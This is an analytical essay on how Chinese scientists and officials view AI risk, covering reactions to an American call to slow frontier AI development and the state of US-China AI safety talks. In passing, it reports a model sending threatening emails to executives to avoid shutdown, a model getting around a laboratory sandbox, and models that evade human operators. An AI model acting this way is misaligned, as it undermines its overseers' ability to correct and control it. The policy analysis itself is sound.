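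The wider public is optimistic too. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 percent of people in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, against 35 percent of Americans. Vivian Wang, who wrote the report, suggests that Chinese people encounter AI mostly as free and useful services, such as chatbots that help them avoid hospital queues, and that decades of rapid modernisation have accustomed them to technology that improves their lives. She adds that the government promotes AI heavily and may be silencing pessimists. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. Lawfare similarly argues that China can look more practical about AI partly because the state suppresses dissent. The polls may therefore overstate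 Chinese optimism, but nobody knows by how much.

Sheehan's claim is about scientists and the officials they advise, so public optimism does not refute it. Governments often disagree with their publics about technology. In the United States, majorities in 2023 polls supported a pause, but the president rejected a slowdown in 2026. The Chinese polls do suggest that China's leaders are under little popular pressure to guard against catastrophic AI, so any action would have to start with the elite.

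Another complaint is that the scientists' ideas are too vague to matter. Logogram examined three who had spoken out on safety but received less Western attention than Yao. The first, Huang Tiejun, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and coauthored the 2021 paper. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, but later argued that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. He also credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which Logogram finds implausible. His academy has produced little safety research.

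Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab is best known for the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. He and his coauthors also proposed a three-layer roadmap that goes from rough alignment, through methods that let people intervene in a system, to systems that reflect on their own values. Logogram found the sorting odd because the roadmap separates training techniques that work in similar ways and lists the oversight of very capable systems as if a mature method for it already existed.

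Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, has warned of catastrophe if machines develop "subjective consciousness". But in 2022 he said that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary, meaning that neural networks are hard to control, so "loss of control" does not always refer to a powerful system escaping its operators. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to emphasise the risks.

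These are good criticisms, but they don't show that the scientists are insincere. People can be confused about a problem and still worry about it, and Zhou's laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Some scientists are also specific about the risks. In 2025 Yao illustrated existential risk with a case in which a model sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down, as Fu (2025) reports in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*. Vagueness is a bigger problem for the next step in Sheehan's argument, from scientists' concern to policy, because regulators cannot write a testing rule from an idea as vague as the 45-degree line.

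### What the state security minister fears

Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September 2026, which warns about American hacking models, appeared in a magazine affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration. As minister of state security, Chen oversees foreign intelligence and domestic political policing. The essay is unusually thorough for an official in that job, and it has become the main evidence for people who think the leadership fears something other than runaway AI.

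Chen listed six kinds of risk, starting with threats to the Party's rule. He wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply and in huge quantities, which "poses a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security" (translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). He warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. He listed hacking next and named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The other four risks were espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and warfare.

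Catherine Thorbecke points out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction. She concludes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Chen also did not want to slow AI development. In David Cowhig's 2026 translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he described AI as a "strategic industry", with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. He asked for specific AI laws, more research into chips and software, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings.

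That last request echoes Xi's calls for monitoring and early warning, which some analysts have taken as a sign of concern about frontier AI. But Chen used the same language about a list that begins with political rumours, so we can't tell from the wording alone which danger is meant.

Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, makes the most developed argument on the essay. She thinks Americans weigh safety against speed, while the Chinese government mainly weighs control against speed. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration guard the Party's control over information. The planning commission and the industry ministry push for rapid adoption, with a target of more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2030. People who worry about frontier risks have far less authority than either group. She also writes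 that when Xi says "human control", it is unclear whose control he means.

This is a serious challenge to Sheehan's view that scientists have good access to policy, because access to a weak ministry isn't worth much. The best reply is that the institutions are not so clearly divided. The Cyberspace Administration exists to police content, but Martin reports that one day after Chen's essay appeared, it released a new version of its AI governance framework that included a frontier risk, "loss of control", among its core risks. Xi had warned about loss of control in July, and the *Qiushi* article followed in November. One would also expect a state security minister to begin with political security, whatever his colleagues thought about AI.

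But the framework is guidance, while the rules on political content are binding. Lee observes that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking those rules than about future dangerous capabilities, since a violation can ruin their business. Her account of priorities therefore seems right, even though loss of control is now clearly among them.

Jobs and wasted money also compete for attention. Sheehan himself writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fears of AI-driven unemployment have risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as he can tell, senior officials. The Party has also begun to worry about the public's fears. Fu collected complaints from Chinese academics and officials that local governments were duplicating AI projects and running up debts. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing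 power and new energy vehicles. Fu's account mentions existential risk only briefly, near the end.

Concern about jobs is compatible with concern about catastrophe, since both assume that AI will become very capable. The concern that AI is overhyped is harder to reconcile with worry about catastrophe. In 2025, the chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration said that large models were still far from being real production tools, which gave his colleagues a reason to put off worrying about superintelligence. The rapid progress of 2026 has made his view much harder to defend.

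### Pacing meets "development is paramount"

Chinese leaders might sincerely fear AI and still refuse to give up any progress for safety. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* connects this attitude to a saying that Mao adapted from Stalin, "those who fall behind get beaten", and argues that for Chinese policymakers slowing development "was never an option". An American proposal in September 2026 gave Beijing a chance to show whether it still ruled out slowing down.

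On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for frontier AI development to be deliberately slowed, which he called "pacing". He said this would require cooperation with China, but also called for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, dismissed "fear-mongering" that would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance", as ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports. The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script". In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

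Reports differ on what Guo was rejecting. The Associated Press's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes his target as Amodei's warning about Chinese AI, while ChinaTechNews.com describes it as the American debate in general. Refusing to slow down is also weak evidence that a government doesn't fear AI. On the day of Guo's remarks, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president.

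Sheehan and Zhuang replied in November that outsiders had mistaken an attack on Amodei for a rejection of pacing. Chinese officials had not responded when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies raised the idea of slowing down in June and July. They reacted only when Amodei combined the idea with criticism of the Communist Party and a plan to hold Chinese companies back. The state newspapers then wrote mostly about his treatment of China and said little about pacing. Much of the coverage in Chinese business and technology media was factual and described the positions of different executives. Many of the skeptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others asked whether a slowdown could work.

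Other Chinese reactions support this reading. In the *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quoted experts who thought that both American camps wanted to contain China (*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Yet two days earlier, Chen Qingrui (2026) argued in the same newspaper that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the risks (*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, expressed both fear and distrust in a blog post that Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu felt that he had to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him, and he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He feared losing his craft and a few companies hoarding power, not human extinction.

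Sheehan and Zhuang have weaker evidence for their most interesting claim, that some influential members of China's AI policy community have become more worried about frontier risks and are interested in pacing as one response. They learned this in conversations that nobody else can check. People who talk to researchers from an American think tank may also be more worried than their colleagues, or more inclined to say so. Sheehan and Zhuang don't overstate the result, since they say the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

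Two weeks later, several senior advisers publicly gave a less encouraging answer. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026) reports his remarks in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, drawing on a South China Morning Post report. Gong Ke, who runs a state-linked institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace. He suggested regulating AI like civil aviation, with companies free to innovate but subject to strict safety requirements.

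Sheehan and Zhuang's explanation does not explain these remarks very well. Gao and Gong objected to slowing down itself, not only to the way Americans talk about China. Even Gao, whose 2021 paper is Sheehan's earliest substantial evidence of concern, put development first. The remarks don't contradict Sheehan's 2024 article, because he never predicted that China would slow down, but they are evidence against reading it as a sign that China would accept a pause.

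Gao did make an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which he would restrict. Such systems are close to the self-improving AGI in his 2021 paper. Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, pointed out that waiting for such a system is difficult because the companies that build the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they have set. If Xue is right, Gao's restrictions would need to apply to models that still look safe, and some of those restrictions would slow development.

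## What does it imply for Western strategy and US-China talks?

Sheehan's evidence matters outside China largely because of one argument about American policy. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, often hears it in conversations about AI safety, and he sets it out in four steps:

1. America must slow AI development down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
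2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. So America cannot slow down either.

Thompson has heard many people in and around the AI industry admit they aren't experts on China and then defend a strategy that depends on how China will behave. He spent two weeks consulting a dozen China experts, including Sheehan.

The 2024 article only partly addresses the third step. It has become hard to maintain that China's scientists and leaders don't believe in the danger, which is one reason to think China will never slow down. But a government can fear a technology and still build it as fast as it can, which is roughly what Sheehan expected of Beijing. China may also act differently while America races than it would if Washington offered to slow down too. Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, so nobody has seen Beijing respond to such an offer. Gao Wen's remarks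 in December suggest that Beijing could easily refuse.

The evidence doesn't affect the first two steps. The first depends on how dangerous AI is, which Sheehan declined to judge. The second depends on how much America would lose by slowing down alone, which Chinese scientists' opinions can't settle. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* comes closer to addressing that question. It argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain", meaning they might help America as easily as hurt it. This argument is more plausible for testing and safety research than for a deliberate pause of many months.

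Sheehan did comment on the second step when Thompson asked whether American companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with China, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Sheehan said the dynamic is real, but he doubted that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that it would, because China, if it were first, could disable America's cyber and nuclear forces and keep the country in permanent subservience. According to Sheehan, specialists in nuclear security find this very hard to believe. If they are right, coming second would harm America less than the argument assumes, and so would slowing down. This challenges the four steps more directly than anything in the 2024 article, though it rests on Sheehan's report of what other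 experts think.

### The 2024 advice and the nuclear precedent

Sheehan ended his 2024 article with a short, cautious passage on international engagement. He wrote that Washington and Beijing both have good reason to suspect each other's motives, and that if very powerful systems are on the way, the pressure to build them first will be immense. He therefore called binding agreements on frontier AI "a long shot", but he saw some room for narrow technical exchanges about how to test for and reduce risks that cross borders. These exchanges would require both sides to recognise a common threat, which he thought was closer to happening than it had been a year earlier.

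Sheehan cites a precedent from the Cold War, when, by his account, the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. This technology did not make warheads more destructive, and an accidental explosion on either side could have started a war that ruined both, so each country had a selfish reason to want the other to have it.

Sheehan admitted that the comparison has an important limit, because no such technology exists for AI. Even if somebody invented one, he expected enormous technical, strategic and political obstacles to sharing it. Engineers understood what an accidental detonation was and could design against it, but the world's leading AI scientists still do not know how to keep AI systems safe as they become more powerful. Safety is also harder to separate from performance in AI, since a method that makes a model follow instructions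 more reliably makes it a better product and perhaps a better weapon.

### AI safety in parallel

Two years later, with a government dialogue on the way, Sheehan made a fuller proposal, "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Each country would keep developing AI and would reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Washington and Beijing would make the most important decisions separately, out of national and political self-interest. Sheehan thinks it matters far more that both governments get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things.

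US-China talks would help improve safety in both countries, which matters because an AI catastrophe in one could spread to the other. Officials could warn each other of new threats and compare ways of detecting dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover new pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator. Less sensitive subjects could be discussed in Track II dialogues like IDAIS. Sheehan thinks the United States has more to offer on technical research for now, but he warns that the next breakthrough in testing could well come from China.

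China has more experience than the US in regulating AI. In Sheehan's view, Chinese officials built their system for registering and testing models without dramatically slowing innovation, and experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards. He thinks Americans could learn from how this system works, though he doesn't want them to copy the rules, many of which conflict with free speech. The system mostly checks content, so it would offer Americans a way of examining models but not a ready-made test for catastrophic risk.

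Some exchanges would be dangerous, because learning how to test for a capability can come close to learning how to build it. Sheehan would share only what helps safety much more than it helps performance. For example, he says Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If the technical details are too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

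The rule is sensible but hard to apply. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model is 25 percent safer, and a technique's effect on performance may become clear only after other developers have tried it, when it is too late to take it back. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he thinks Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to American laboratories and then build on the results. Sharing safety methods might therefore also encourage them to do even less of their own research. Americans would still be better off than if Chinese companies copied only the capabilities.

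The second purpose of talks is to let each government know what the other is doing. Without that information, Sheehan writes, leaders will assume that their rivals have abandoned safety to win, and will race harder themselves. He does not ask them to trust each other. American officials can't just take the word of a Chinese counterpart who says that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but over several meetings they can tell whether that person has thought about the risk and knows what safeguards it would need, even if they remain unsure of Beijing's intentions.

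This is a good argument for talks, but the Chinese experts who take part may not be the ones making decisions. Yao or Xue Lan would persuade foreign visitors that they understand the risk of losing control of AI. If Lee is right that such experts have little power, American officials could understand the experts' views accurately and still be misled about the government.

Sheehan thinks the US should refuse if China offers to do more on safety in return for looser American export controls on chips. He argues that safety work needs sustained effort, and that a government doing it as a favour to another would do it badly. He accepts that the whole approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

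### Other strategies

Dario Amodei starts from the same rivalry and puts more weight on America's lead. His September plan combines pacing with tighter chip controls. The two fit together if America can use its lead to make time for safety, since a country a year ahead can give several months to safety and still be in front. An older essay, *The Free World Must Prevail* from Situational Awareness, similarly argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because a close race is the most dangerous kind. If this is right, the second of Thompson's four steps is too strong, because America could slow down somewhat without China's agreement for as long as its lead lasted.

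The Trump administration has adopted the chip controls without the slowdown. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that keeping the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few while trying to develop their own chips.

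A strategy of staying ahead could make Chinese developers less careful, if Singer and Sheehan are right that Beijing loosens its rules when it feels weak. The strategy also feeds suspicion. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared losing the race, and that they expected more controls to follow. The new restrictions came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Still, export controls don't rule out Sheehan's proposal, which requires only that nobody negotiate over them in safety talks.

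The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants much more ambitious agreements, treats China's statements as evidence that Beijing would like to coordinate. Besides Xi's 2026 speech, its memo quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. It also quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

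These quotations do show that China has asked for international rules repeatedly and at a high level. The American position is close to the opposite. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China is therefore not solely to blame for the lack of a treaty. But asking for rules under the United Nations, where China has many friends, is different from accepting limits on its own laboratories, which no official in the memo offers to do. MIRI does not say in the memo what terms Beijing might sign, and its most alarming quotations come from scholars such as Zeng Yi, who do not speak for the government.

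Sheehan and MIRI disagree partly about what is likely to go wrong. If the main danger is that developers don't know how to test or control their models, each country can reduce it by learning how, and sharing methods would help a great deal. But if the race itself is the main danger, better tests may not be enough, because each government will be tempted to ignore a bad result when its rival is close behind. The two countries would then eventually need limits that bind them both. Sheehan treats such limits as a bonus, which seems the more realistic starting point given how far apart the governments are, but doesn't reduce the need for them.

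Others expect little from either leader, though the headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds, "Don't count them out either." After the summit that followed, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

### What the two governments have agreed

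Researchers at Fudan University trace official talks on AI to a meeting between Xi and President Biden in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials then met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow and included no way to verify it. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety, which ended only when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026.

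China was more open than the US about what the two presidents agreed on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed to a government dialogue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI, although Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the trip's most important achievements.

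Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held talks in New York on 20 September, and four days later China's commerce ministry said that the latest round of trade consultations had included the first dialogue on AI. According to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it took place under the mechanism that the two countries use for economic and trade negotiations. That setting fits poorly with Sheehan's wish to keep the conversation free of bargaining, because the same officials discuss tariffs there and one side could easily offer a concession on safety in return for one on trade.

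Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the clearest agreement so far. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They published nearly identical sentences on this, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House said both leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

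Neither sentence defines an incident. Stan reports that the Americans had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that count as threats to national security. That might cover an attack on a power grid, but it is less clear whether it would cover the break-in at Hugging Face or a model that got around the sandbox in a government laboratory. The last two are the cases in which the other country would learn something about loss of control from a warning.

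The governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue but described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", in the words of Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Kratsios had said the talks must not go in that direction.

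It is unclear whether the November round took place. According to an 11 November report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, Bessent told an American audience that work on a new round had begun and that the two governments were building direct channels for warnings. The report's Chinese wording could mean that officials had started talking or only that they had started preparing. Neither government appears to have announced a completed session since.

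Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Americans made larger claims about this meeting than the Chinese did. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to set basic safety limits. The next day Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

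The official Chinese account of the meeting, which Xinhua issued the same day, confirms much less. Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety/security risks, and make sure AI always remains under human control. Trump proposes closer cooperation on several subjects, including superintelligence. The account mentions no guardrails, joint rules or military AI. These omissions don't prove that Trump and Bessent were wrong, since such summaries leave out a lot, and Bessent's version would fit Xi's line about human control. But that line goes back to the 2021 ethical norms, and the account presents it as something Xi urged rather than something both leaders signed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) adds that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, which makes it harder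 to guess what rules he had in mind.

So far, the two governments have publicly confirmed a dialogue and a plan to warn each other about incidents. This is close to the modest exchange Sheehan thought possible, except that neither government has reported sharing any method for testing or controlling a model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
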